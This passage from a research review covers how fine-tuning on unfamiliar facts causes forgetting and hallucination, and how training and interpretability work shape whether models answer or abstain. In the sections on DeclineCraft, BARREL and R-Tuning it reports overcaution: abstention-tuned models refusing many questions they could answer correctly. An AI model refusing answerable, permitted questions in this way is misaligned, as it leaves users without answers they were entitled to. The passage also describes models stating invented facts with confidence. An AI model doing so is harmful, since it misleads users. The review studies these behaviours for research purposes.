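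A base model doesn't reliably answer questions unless the prompt shows it how. Each prompt therefore began with four solved examples of the same kind of question. For every question, the team made up ten such prompts with different examples. From each prompt they took one greedy answer, for which the model picks the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the listed one exactly. They call the resulting scheme SliCK, for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge:

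| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | all correct | any result | 24% |
| Maybe known | some correct | any result | 23% |
| Weakly known | none correct | at least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct | 36% |

Exact matching can make a known fact look unknown, so the team checked 100 answers that had failed to match and found that 90 were wrong. The fine-tuned models were also right on at most 3.2% of the test questions classed as unknown, so few of those facts can have been known before fine-tuning.

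Inventing unknown facts would have taken much less work, but an invented fact can contradict something the model has stored. Training on a false birthplace for Barack Obama, for example, would test how a model handles corrections rather than how it learns unknown facts.

### What unknown facts do to known ones

Each training set had 6,142 questions with their correct answers, and the sets differed only in their share of unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues trained for 50 epochs (passes over the data), after which the model reproduced every training answer. They also used early stopping, which means saving the version that did best on a separate set of questions, usually after 5 to 10 epochs.

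With early stopping, the unknown facts did no harm, since deleting them from the training set gave almost the same test accuracy. When training stopped, the model had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones, which took much longer to learn. After 50 epochs it had learned all the examples, and the more unknown facts the set contained, the worse the model did on the test. Deleting the unknown facts beforehand prevented most of this damage.

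The clearest case is the model that trained on unknown facts only. The table gives its accuracy on test questions that were not in the training data:

| Test questions | Early stopping | After 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Maybe known | 52.9% | 36.6% |
| Weakly known | 6.5% | 12.2% |
| Unknown | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| All | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Before fine-tuning, the model answered every highly known question correctly under all ten prompts. Afterward, it missed more than four in ten of them. Long training alone doesn't explain this, because a model trained for the same 50 epochs on highly known facts still answered 98.4% of such questions correctly.

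Gekhman and colleagues summarized all their runs in a linear model, which predicts test accuracy in percent from what the model has learned so far:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training examples that the model now answers correctly, and $|D|$ is the size of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown, a model that has learned all of it should score 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4%. If training stops when the model has learned only the known half, it should score about 40.6%. The actual scores were 38.8% after 50 epochs and 43.0% with early stopping. Both are about 2.4 points above the predictions, but the difference between them is almost exactly what the formula gives. The formula is less accurate for the model trained only on unknown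 facts, which scored 25.8% against a predicted 28.6%.

The model also got worse at the seven kinds of question that were absent from training, though by at most 6 points compared with 14, and the coefficients in the linear model shrank to 3.2 and −3.0. Learning where unfamiliar places are made the model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that it had probably learned a general behavior of giving answers with no basis in its stored knowledge, much as Schulman had predicted.

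Their measurements can't establish that, however. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model could answer before fine-tuning, which is factual forgetting. Test accuracy doesn't measure how ready a model is to guess, and the models trained on factual answers alone answered every test question, so there were no abstentions to count. The experiment used a single model and doesn't show why it lost the known facts.

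### Three explanations for the loss

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, investigated why fine-tuning on unknown facts makes a model lose known ones. They first repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, training it on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, and tested the model on other highly known facts held out of training. Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When the training set had no unknown facts, accuracy ended at 95.8%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, ending at about 85% with unknown facts and at least 95% without them.

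Kaplan and colleagues considered three possible causes, each with its own prediction:

- **Learned answering behavior.** Every training example rewards the model for answering, whether or not it has stored the fact, so it drifts toward ungrounded answers. On this account, an unknown fact should do the same harm whatever it is about.
- **Limited capacity.** The model runs out of room, and new facts push out old ones. The loss should be spread over all kinds of facts and grow with the number of new ones.
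- **Interference.** New facts disturb stored facts about similar things. The loss should be greatest where the new names resemble the old ones.

To compare these predictions, they used only questions about which country a place is in, and made up the places. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They assigned each place a real country. The number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million, and the model learned all of them in every run.

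Fine-tuning on a million name-like places lowered accuracy on real places the model had known by 39 points. Fine-tuning on random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points, regardless of how many were used. The losses changed little when invented country names or random codes replaced the countries as answers, at 38 to 41 points for name-like places and about 4 for identifiers.

They also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with fragments of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each type of name was to its representations of real cities. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The losses after training on 10,000 facts of each type follow the same order:

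| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Pieces of real names only | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A shortage of capacity is unlikely to explain these results, since the model stored a million facts about random identifiers with little loss of what it already knew. Each fact is a choice among roughly 200 countries, so a million of them take only about 8 million bits. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, a model of this size could hold 3 billion bits.

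The case against learned answering behavior is good but less complete. A habit that applied to every question would have done equal damage in all conditions, but the damage differed. However, a habit could also depend on what a question looks like. A model that learned to guess about things called "Loc_" followed by random characters might not guess about Milan, while a model that learned to guess about Bergadena might well do so. That would produce the same graded pattern. But this explanation needs an extra assumption to account for the lost facts. According to the behavior-cloning argument, a student learns to answer when it has nothing stored. That doesn't explain why a model that has stored "Italy" for Milan should stop using it.

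Kaplan and colleagues also looked for signs of interference inside the model by measuring how far its representations of held-out real places moved during training, using cosine distance at a middle layer. In the first epoch the distance rose to about 5% in every condition, presumably because the model was learning the format. It stayed there when the model trained on random identifiers but climbed to about 11% when it trained on name-like places, the condition in which it also lost the most facts about real places.

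### An associative memory with overlapping keys

Kaplan and colleagues explain in four steps why similarity should matter. They treat the model's store of facts as an associative memory, which retrieves an answer when given a matching key.

1. **Storage.** Each subject $x$, such as Milan, has a key $k_x$, the vector that represents it inside the model. Each possible answer $y$, such as Italy, has an output vector $u_y$. If $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$, the memory $W$ is a sum over all stored facts, and the score of answer $y$ for subject $x$ is $s_y(x)$:

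$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\,k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

The model gives the answer with the highest score. In practice, keys overlap, so each fact interferes slightly with the model's reading of facts with similar keys. Keys at right angles would prevent this interference.

2. **Writing a new fact.** One training step on a new subject $x_j$ with answer $a_j$ changes the memory by

$$\Delta W_j = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar u_j)\,k_{x_j}^\top$$

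Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and $\bar u_j$ is the average of the output vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The step moves the output for $x_j$ away from this average and toward the new answer.

3. **The effect on an old fact.** For a subject $x_h$ that the model already knows, the same step changes the score of answer $y$ by

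$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle \cdot \rho_{jh}, \qquad \rho_{jh} = \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle$$

The first factor depends on the answers and sets the size of the push. The second, $\rho_{jh}$, is the overlap between the two keys and determines how much of the push reaches the old fact. Suppose that learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of Greece relative to Italy by 3 for Bergadena, and that for Milan, Italy's score was 2 higher than Greece's before training. If the overlap is 0.7, Milan gets a push of 2.1 toward Greece, and the model now places it there. If the overlap is 0.1, the push is 0.3, and the model still places Milan in Italy.

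4. **Many new facts.** The pushes from $M$ new facts point in various directions and partly cancel. What remains varies with the square root of $S_h$, the sum of the squared overlaps. If $d$ is the number of dimensions of the key vectors, its typical size $\sigma_h$ follows

$$\sigma_h \propto \eta\sqrt{\frac{S_h}{d}}, \qquad S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\rho_{jh}^2$$

The risk of forgetting an old fact falls as the ratio $m_h/\sigma_h$ grows, where $m_h$ is the lead of the correct answer over its nearest rival. A fact is more likely to be lost if its lead was small, if there are many new facts, or if they overlap with it strongly.

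The last of these fits another of their results. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on held-out facts it only maybe knew fell from 64% to 43%, a larger loss than for highly known facts. When the model retrieves a fact under some prompts and not others, the correct answer probably has only a small lead over the alternatives.

If we put the measured similarities into the formula, $S_h$ is at least 200,000 for a million random identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45. For 10,000 name-like places it can't exceed 10,000, because no overlap is greater than 1. Other things being equal, the identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but the loss was at most 4 points with identifiers and 10.3 with names. One possible reason is that the model's representations share a large common component, which inflates the cosines, so the overlap that matters may be far smaller for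 identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as a qualitative way to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, and it does that well when the number of new facts is the same.

### Two ways to protect old facts

If learning new facts makes a model forget old ones, one remedy is to keep it from storing the new facts. These language models alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which seem to hold much of the factual knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues froze the feed-forward layers and trained only the attention layers. The model learned the question format but almost none of the unknown facts, and it kept most of the facts it already knew.

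Their other remedy lets the model learn new facts. They first trained it for one epoch on known facts only and froze a copy. They then continued on the full training set with a second term in the loss, the forward KL divergence from the frozen copy to the model in training:

$$\text{loss} = \text{next-token loss} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{copy}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}})$$

They call this self-distillation. The frozen copy only discourages the student from changing its predictions more than the new facts require. This has little in common with learning from a larger model, because the frozen copy contains no knowledge that the student lacks.

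| Training on Qwen2.5-1.5B | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| All weights, no unknown facts in the data | none | 95.8% |

Self-distillation reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2 and still let the model learn nearly all the new facts. Methods that restrict how the weights change, such as a penalty for moving them away from a saved copy, left accuracy on held-out facts between 80% and 84%. On the memory account, this may be because a penalty on the weights treats every change alike, while the KL term directly resists changes in the scores of competing answers. The KL term worked almost as well when the team applied it only to the 76 tokens that the frozen copy rated most probable at each position,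 but it didn't help when they used 76 random tokens.

Attention-only training is less dependable. On the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the attention weights no longer protected the old facts, so the team had to limit training to one matrix in each attention layer.

They also tried both remedies on a small model learning from a larger one's output, using 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the data that GPT-3.5 had generated for Stanford's small model. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the highest level in any run under ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 points below it with self-distillation, and 0.9 points below it with attention-only training. But accuracy had risen before it fell, so ordinary fine-tuning left it only 2.6 points below the base model's, a difference of about six of the 229 test questions. Copying GPT-3.5 for five epochs thus made the student forget rather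 little. It may have made the student guess more, but the test did not measure that.

### Answers with intermediate steps

The training answers in these controlled experiments are a few words long, whereas a reasoning trace states a fact and then uses it over hundreds or thousands of tokens. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment somewhat closer to that situation. The researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of them, making those people known to the model. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of the known people, in some runs replacing part of this data with questions about the 1,000 unknown people. They tested it on the other 1,000 known people.

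The first experiments used short answers. When all the training questions about birth years concerned unfamiliar people, accuracy on the birth years of known people fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on each of the other three attributes also fell by more than half when all the training questions about that attribute concerned unfamiliar people. In each case, accuracy fell little on the attributes whose training questions were left unchanged. A small number of unfamiliar people did far more harm if the training data contained no known people for the same attribute. Developers therefore can't assume that a low overall share of unknown facts is safe, because all the training facts on one topic may be unknown.

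The team also wrote twelve reasoning tasks with worked answers. One task is to find the field of someone's major. A worked answer gives the person's major as dentistry, places dentistry within medicine, and ends with "Medicine". When one task used unfamiliar people, accuracy on that task fell by 6.5 to 58.6 points (an average of 31, calculated from the published scores), while the other reasoning tasks hardly changed. The effect on short questions was erratic. Accuracy on majors started at 29.7% and ended between 15.7% and 35.5%, depending on the task.

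This shows that facts inside a chain of steps can cause the same kind of damage as facts in short answers. However, the worked answers are fixed templates of a few sentences, without the false starts and second thoughts common in real traces, and every test question was about a person the model had learned about.

Dang and colleagues attribute the spread of the damage to shared wording. Training on unfamiliar people still lowered accuracy by 18.8% when they slightly rephrased a reasoning question, and by 16.6% when they used similar words to ask something different. Accuracy fell by only 6.7% when they kept the meaning but changed most of the words. This result complements that of Kaplan and colleagues, who varied the names and kept the question the same.

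### Damaged memories or damaged access

Dang and colleagues found signs that a model that answers wrongly after fine-tuning often still has the fact in its weights. Models that had learned about unfamiliar people attended less to the person's name as they began to state the fact. The team then placed questions about known people, which made up 20% of the data, at the end of training. Accuracy on short questions rose almost to that of a model trained on known people throughout. The same questions helped less when the team shuffled them into the rest of the data. Accuracy also recovered on attributes that the added questions did not cover, so the model can't simply have relearned the missing facts.

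*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines questions that a model got right before fine-tuning and wrong afterward. Most of the recall failures were answers in the wrong format or at the wrong length, and few simply named the wrong entity. Strict scoring can therefore overstate how much a model has forgotten. This is less of a concern for Dang and colleagues' results, because their training and test questions had the same format.

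In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small, 44-million-parameter model from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people and then fine-tuned it on new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data reduced how much the model eventually forgot but did not prevent the early collapse. In a separate run, the team fine-tuned a model on people who had appeared only rarely in its earlier training. Accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%, without the sudden drop.

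This model's attention patterns barely changed throughout training. The team also reproduced the collapse in a tiny network with no attention layers, which suggests that it came from the feed-forward memory. Dang and colleagues worked with a much larger model that had already learned from ordinary text, and both kinds of damage may occur. Either kind affects facts the model already had, and can happen even if the model has no habit of guessing.

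### Confidence about people a model has never met

Zucchet and colleagues also measured what their model predicted about 16,000 people who never appeared in its training data. This measurement is more relevant to answering without knowledge, because the model had no facts about these people to forget.

A model that has no information about a person can still learn which birthplaces are common. Its best prediction assigns each birthplace a probability equal to its frequency in the whole population. Its average loss then equals the entropy of that distribution, which the team uses as a "no knowledge" baseline. An ideal imitator of the kind Weihs and colleagues describe would stay at this baseline for every unfamiliar person. A loss above the baseline means the model puts too much probability on wrong answers.

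Early in training, the model's loss was at the baseline for everyone. Almost as soon as it began to learn facts about individuals, its loss on unfamiliar people rose above the baseline, because it had started to make confident predictions about them too. It was still less confident about them than about people in its training data, so its probabilities held some information about which people were familiar.

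This happened during pre-training, without a teacher model, reasoning traces or fine-tuning. It is also worse than the theory of imitation predicts. Zucchet and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that similarity between names may be responsible. If a model looks up facts by name, an unfamiliar name could partly match a familiar one and retrieve that person's details. If they are right, these partial matches could make a model both forget facts and state others it never learned.

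The result is limited as evidence about distillation because every biography in the data gives a birthplace. Unlike a chatbot, the model never had the option of saying that it didn't know one.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested longer answers in *Stick to What You Know*. They took 3,468 crowd-sourced prompts and responses and had another model remove the claims that Qwen3-4B-Base could not consistently recall, about a fifth of those that depended on knowledge. They then fine-tuned the base model on either the original or the trimmed responses and asked for biographies of 500 people. The model trained on the original responses declined 4 times, and the model trained on the trimmed ones declined 252 times. In the biographies they wrote, Wikipedia supported 36% of the first model's claims and 56% of the second's. The editing model could also replace a response with a refusal if too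 little was left after trimming, so part of the difference may come from training on refusals.

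## Fine-tuning and what a model says when it does not know

Becker and colleagues' two models differed only in the responses they had learned from, but they declined requests at very different rates. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect with short answers in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They found that when a model can't answer a question, its response resembles the target answers used in fine-tuning for other questions it couldn't answer.

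### Changing only the unfamiliar answers

Kang and colleagues first scored how unfamiliar each question was to the pre-trained model, usually Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They showed it a few solved examples, then the question. For TriviaQA, they sampled 12 answers and counted a question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test with options A to D, the score was $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct letter. Their threshold of 0.36 corresponds to a $p$ of about 70%. Both criteria are much looser than the definition of an unknown fact in SliCK. A TriviaQA question that the model gets right five times out of 12 counts as unfamiliar, even though the model has probably stored something about the answer.

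Their hypothesis concerns how a model lowers its training loss. On a familiar question, it can learn to output an answer it has already stored. On an unfamiliar one it has nothing to output, but it can still learn which responses are common among the unfamiliar examples. The best response of this kind ignores the question altogether:

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

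Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target for question $x_i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. In supervised fine-tuning, $P_{\text{unf}}$ is the mix of target answers in that set, the same kind of average that Weihs and colleagues' ideal imitator produces. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would also fall back on $P_{\text{unf}}$ for new unfamiliar questions.

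They tested this on MMLU by training one model on each of two datasets. In the first dataset, the target letters were spread evenly over the four options. In the second, the targets were spread evenly for familiar questions but were half B and half C for unfamiliar ones. Both models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even split over the four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

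The TriviaQA experiment used three sets of target answers:

| Target answers in training | Responses as test questions become less familiar |
|---|---|
| True answers to all questions | More and more wrong answers |
| True answers to familiar questions, "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones | More and more "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" to randomly chosen questions, as many as in the second set | No change in the mix of answers and "I don't know" |

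The paper presents these results as charts and prints no percentages for them. The TriviaQA pattern also appeared with another model, Mistral 7B.

The first two TriviaQA models trained on the same questions, containing the same obscure names, but one guessed and the other abstained. The names alone therefore can't explain the wrong answers, and the target answers must have made the difference. This is good evidence for the behavioral account, in which fine-tuning teaches a model how to respond when it has no stored answer. It also complements Kaplan and colleagues' finding that changing the answers left forgetting about the same, while changing the names greatly reduced it. The names seem to determine which stored facts fine-tuning damages, while the answers determine what the model says when it has no fact to state.

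A base model that has just seen a few solved examples will usually answer the next question even when it doesn't know the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that training on true answers made the model guess more than before. The MMLU result is more informative on this point, since the pre-trained model had no evident reason to favor B and C on hard questions and must have learned to do so in fine-tuning.

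The third TriviaQA model is the most relevant to distillation. Its training data contained "I don't know" as often as the second model's, but on questions unrelated to the gaps in its own knowledge, and it learned how often to abstain but not when. A student that copies its teacher's abstentions is in a similar but slightly better position, because facts rare enough to be missing from a large model will usually be missing from a small one too.

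Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. Kang and colleagues rewarded a correct answer with 2 points and a wrong one with −3. Abstaining earned −3 in one version and 0 in the other. A blind guess among four options earns −1.75 on average, so guessing is better in the first version and abstaining is better in the second. On unfamiliar questions, the models learned to do whichever scored higher on average. When abstaining earns 0, answering scores higher only if the model's chance of being right exceeds 60%. Before reinforcement learning, the team had trained the TriviaQA model to say "I don't know" 40% of the time, which provided the examples of abstaining that Goldberg thought would be needed.

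### Long answers and a judge that trusts too much

Relabeling is harder for long texts, because one biography can mix facts the model has stored with facts it has not. Kang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning for these texts, with a reward model (a second model) scoring the responses. But a reward model can lack knowledge too. If its training data contain many true statements that it can't check, it may learn to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general.

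To test this, the team built two reward models from Llama 2 7B, one trained on responses by GPT-3.5 and the other on responses by Llama 2 itself. The prompts were the same for both, and an automated fact-checker scored the responses, adding 2 points for each true claim and subtracting 3 for each false one. On unfamiliar subjects, the reward model trained on GPT-3.5's responses gave scores far above the true ones. The other did not, because most of the unfamiliar claims in its training data were Llama 2's own mistakes.

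Each reward model then trained a writer, also based on Llama 2 7B. An earlier version of the paper, by Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), gives the average share of facts that were true:

| Training of the writer | Biographies | Book and film plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, judge trained on GPT-3.5's text | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, judge trained on Llama 2's text | 64% | 80% |

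The last writer, which had the more cautious judge, stated about as many true facts as the second writer and far fewer false ones. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an obscure puppet show, the supervised model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The last writer said only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets, and its only mistake was calling the show a series of short films.

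This comparison is more relevant to the argument about better-informed teachers than the short-answer experiments are. The judge was trained on text from a model that probably had more knowledge, and it learned to give credit to claims it couldn't check. However, the judge only scored text rather than writing it, as a distilled student must. GPT-3.5's responses also differed from Llama 2's in style, which may account for some of the gap.

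### Training a model to abstain where it lacks the fact

If a model's default response comes from the target answers it was trained to give to unfamiliar questions, developers can choose that default by choosing those answers. *R-Tuning* (2023) did this before Kang and colleagues had published their explanation. According to *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024), the model answers each training question once, and its answers are checked to find the questions it doesn't know. The model is then trained to answer those with "I don't know". The table shows the share of questions that three models refused on two tests containing only unanswerable questions. The prompts told the other models that they could refuse.

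| Test and model | Pre-trained | Ordinary fine-tuning | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premises, OpenLLaMA-3B | 10.0% | 2.1% | 87.3% |
| False premises, LLaMA-7B | 8.9% | 18.4% | 96.6% |
| False premises, LLaMA-13B | 24.1% | 6.0% | 95.9% |
| Invented concepts, OpenLLaMA-3B | 7.3% | 1.0% | 95.7% |
| Invented concepts, LLaMA-7B | 2.0% | 20.6% | 99.2% |
| Invented concepts, LLaMA-13B | 4.8% | 2.4% | 98.2% |

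Ordinary fine-tuning made the smallest and largest models refuse less often, as Schulman and Goldberg would have expected, but it made the 7-billion-parameter model refuse more often on both tests. Plain supervised training thus affects abstention less consistently than their argument suggests. R-Tuning's scores are impressive, but these tests reward only refusal, so a model that refused every question would score 100%.

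Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *BARREL*, applied the idea to reasoning models and also counted right and wrong answers. Their main test model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of DeepSeek's six students. The training had four steps:

1. They sampled answers to each training question under several prompts. If at least one was right, the question counted as known.
2. They had GPT-4 write a reasoning trace for each question. For a known question, the trace presents the correct answer with evidence, considers alternatives and confirms the answer. For an unknown one, it considers several candidates, finds the evidence for each too weak, and ends with a refusal such as "Sorry, I don't know".
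3. They fine-tuned the student on these traces.
4. They continued with reinforcement learning, which gave 1 point for a right answer, −0.5 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer.

The test had 3,000 questions from TriviaQA and two other question sets. Telling the student in its prompt that it could express uncertainty raised its abstentions only to 2.7%. Further training gave these results:

| Further training of the student | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
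|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 0.2% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1's traces | 38.4% | 0.9% | 60.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, no reward for abstaining | 47.2% | 0.3% | 52.5% |
| BARREL | 40.7% | about 30% | about 30% |

The two approximate figures follow from the published reliability score of 61.48%. By the paper's definition, this score equals accuracy plus $r(1-r)$, where $r$ is the share of abstentions. The score is an average over three datasets, so $r$ is approximate.

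BARREL gave roughly half as many wrong answers as training on R1's traces, and slightly more right ones. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, it gave about 6.5 fewer right answers per hundred questions, but also about 23 fewer wrong ones. Some of the 6.5 were probably needless refusals, and others may have been lucky guesses that a careful model would not make. The rewards help explain why many wrong answers remained. If a refusal loses half a point, answering has a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above 25%.

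If the knowledge-gap argument is right, traces should do no harm when the student already knows the facts in them. The second row of the table is relevant to this prediction. Yang and colleagues kept R1's traces only for questions that the student could sometimes answer, and training on these did not reduce the student's abstentions. However, the student was already answering 99.8% of the questions, so its abstentions could hardly have fallen. Even when the student knows an answer, the trace leading to it can also mention facts that the student doesn't know.

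*DeclineCraft* (2026) measured needless refusals more directly. It tested models that answer with the help of retrieved documents, including two versions of Trust-Align, which developers had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5 models to abstain. Fine-tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter version's rate of correct abstention from 57.0% to 89.7%, but the fine-tuned model attempted only 42.7% of the answerable questions. Of the 401 it declined, the original Qwen2.5 model had answered 52.4% correctly, so about 210 of the refusals were needless. *DeclineCraft* concludes that such training moves models along the trade-off between attempting and abstaining without improving the trade-off itself.

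Trust-Align is a demanding case for that conclusion because its training targets weren't based on what the model knew. It trained the model to abstain whenever the documents lacked the answer, whereas *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from the model's own memory. But even targets that match the model's knowledge at the start can go out of date. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* points out that a model's knowledge changes during fine-tuning. The model may come to know the answer to a question while the target is still "I don't know", and so learn to refuse questions it can answer.

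Developers can adjust the balance more gradually by changing the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could considerably reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

### Signals of known and unknown names

The second TriviaQA model abstained mainly on unfamiliar questions, including questions it had never seen in training. It could do this only if something inside it differed between familiar and unfamiliar questions. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found such a difference in Google's Gemma 2 models.

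The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal state into a few active directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to a recognizable property of the text. The researchers asked the base models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. One direction was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones, across all four kinds of name.

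Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these directions in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name direction made it refuse almost every time. Removing this direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals, and strengthening the known-name direction reduced them slightly. Similar interventions could make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player or invent details about one who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

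The directions came from the base model, but they affected refusals that the chat model had learned in fine-tuning. Apparently, pre-training produced the signal and fine-tuning connected it to the words "I don't know". If so, later fine-tuning could weaken the connection without removing the signal.

In a 2025 Transformer Circuits Thread paper, Anthropic researchers described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their account, features that promote refusal are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for known names and known answers suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognizes the name, the refusal features weaken, and it answers "Basketball". The model does not know the name Michael Batkin, so the refusal features stay active and it declines to answer the same question about him. When the researchers artificially activated the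 known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a well-known paper that he did not write. Karpathy's name had activated some of the known-name features, though the model had no reliable memory of his papers. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. So features that respond to a familiar name do not reliably indicate whether the model has stored a particular fact about that person. The account is also incomplete, since activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be very strong to have an effect.

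Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined how often such signals fail to produce an abstention. They studied ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using the scores (logits) that a model gives to possible first tokens of its response. Their margin for a question $x$ is

$$\Delta(x) = z_{c^*}(x) - z_{a^*}(x)$$

where $z_{c^*}$ is the highest score of any token that could begin an answer and $z_{a^*}$ is the highest score of any token that could begin an abstention. A positive margin means that the model leans toward answering, and the sign correctly predicted what it went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

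The margin in favor of answering was usually lower for unanswerable questions. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time. But the margin still favored answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions (11% to 41% across models). Parts of the network that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers, while parts that promote abstaining acted later and often too weakly to reverse the result. Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge. However, their questions were unanswerable because they had no definite answer or because the supplied text lacked the necessary information, which is not quite the same as a fact missing from the model's weights.

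### Whether fine-tuning weakens the signals

No published study seems to have measured these signals before and after training on reasoning traces. In the closest test, *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the chat model Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary question answering, using factual questions from HotpotQA. Afterward, the model was much less likely to say so when it couldn't answer a question.

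Shi and colleagues then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Probes trained on the original model still worked well on the fine-tuned one, so the fine-tuned model still represented the difference in much the same form. Its honesty scores also rebounded sharply after only 60 steps of training on examples of admitting ignorance.

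They also reset some neurons to their original values, with a small correction to fit them to the rest of the network. They chose neurons that fine-tuning had changed a lot and that mattered for admitting ignorance but little for HotpotQA. On questions about invented concepts, the gap between refusal rates for unanswerable and answerable questions grew from 14 to 36 percentage points, while accuracy on HotpotQA fell only from 30.7% to 30.3%. Fine-tuning seems to have mostly damaged the link between the signal and the response.

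We would expect this pattern if the student learned to answer without using what it could detect about its own knowledge. But the probes were trained on questions with false premises, and a probe can succeed on these by detecting something odd about the question, even if it can't detect whether the model has stored a particular fact. An ordinary question about the date of a dam failure contains nothing odd, so the probes may not work on it.

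### From short answers to reasoning traces

In all their fine-tuning experiments, Kang and colleagues trained models to produce a letter, a short answer, or a brief description of a person or plot. A reasoning trace gives a student more to learn from, including early remarks like the one that made a wrong date look likely in the Teton Dam example. It's unclear whether a habit learned from long solutions to math problems would carry over to short factual questions.

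BARREL used reasoning traces from another model, but GPT-4 wrote them to fit what the student knew. Trace distillation normally keeps the teacher's ending regardless of what the student knows. A direct test would train two copies of a student on traces from the same teacher for the same questions. For questions the student can't answer, one set of traces would end in the correct answer and the other in an abstention. If the copies then differed in how often they guessed on new questions, the endings would be the cause. Probing both copies before and after training would show whether training had weakened the student's internal signal of not knowing or only the link between that signal and its response.

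## What distillation transfers: facts, skills and manner

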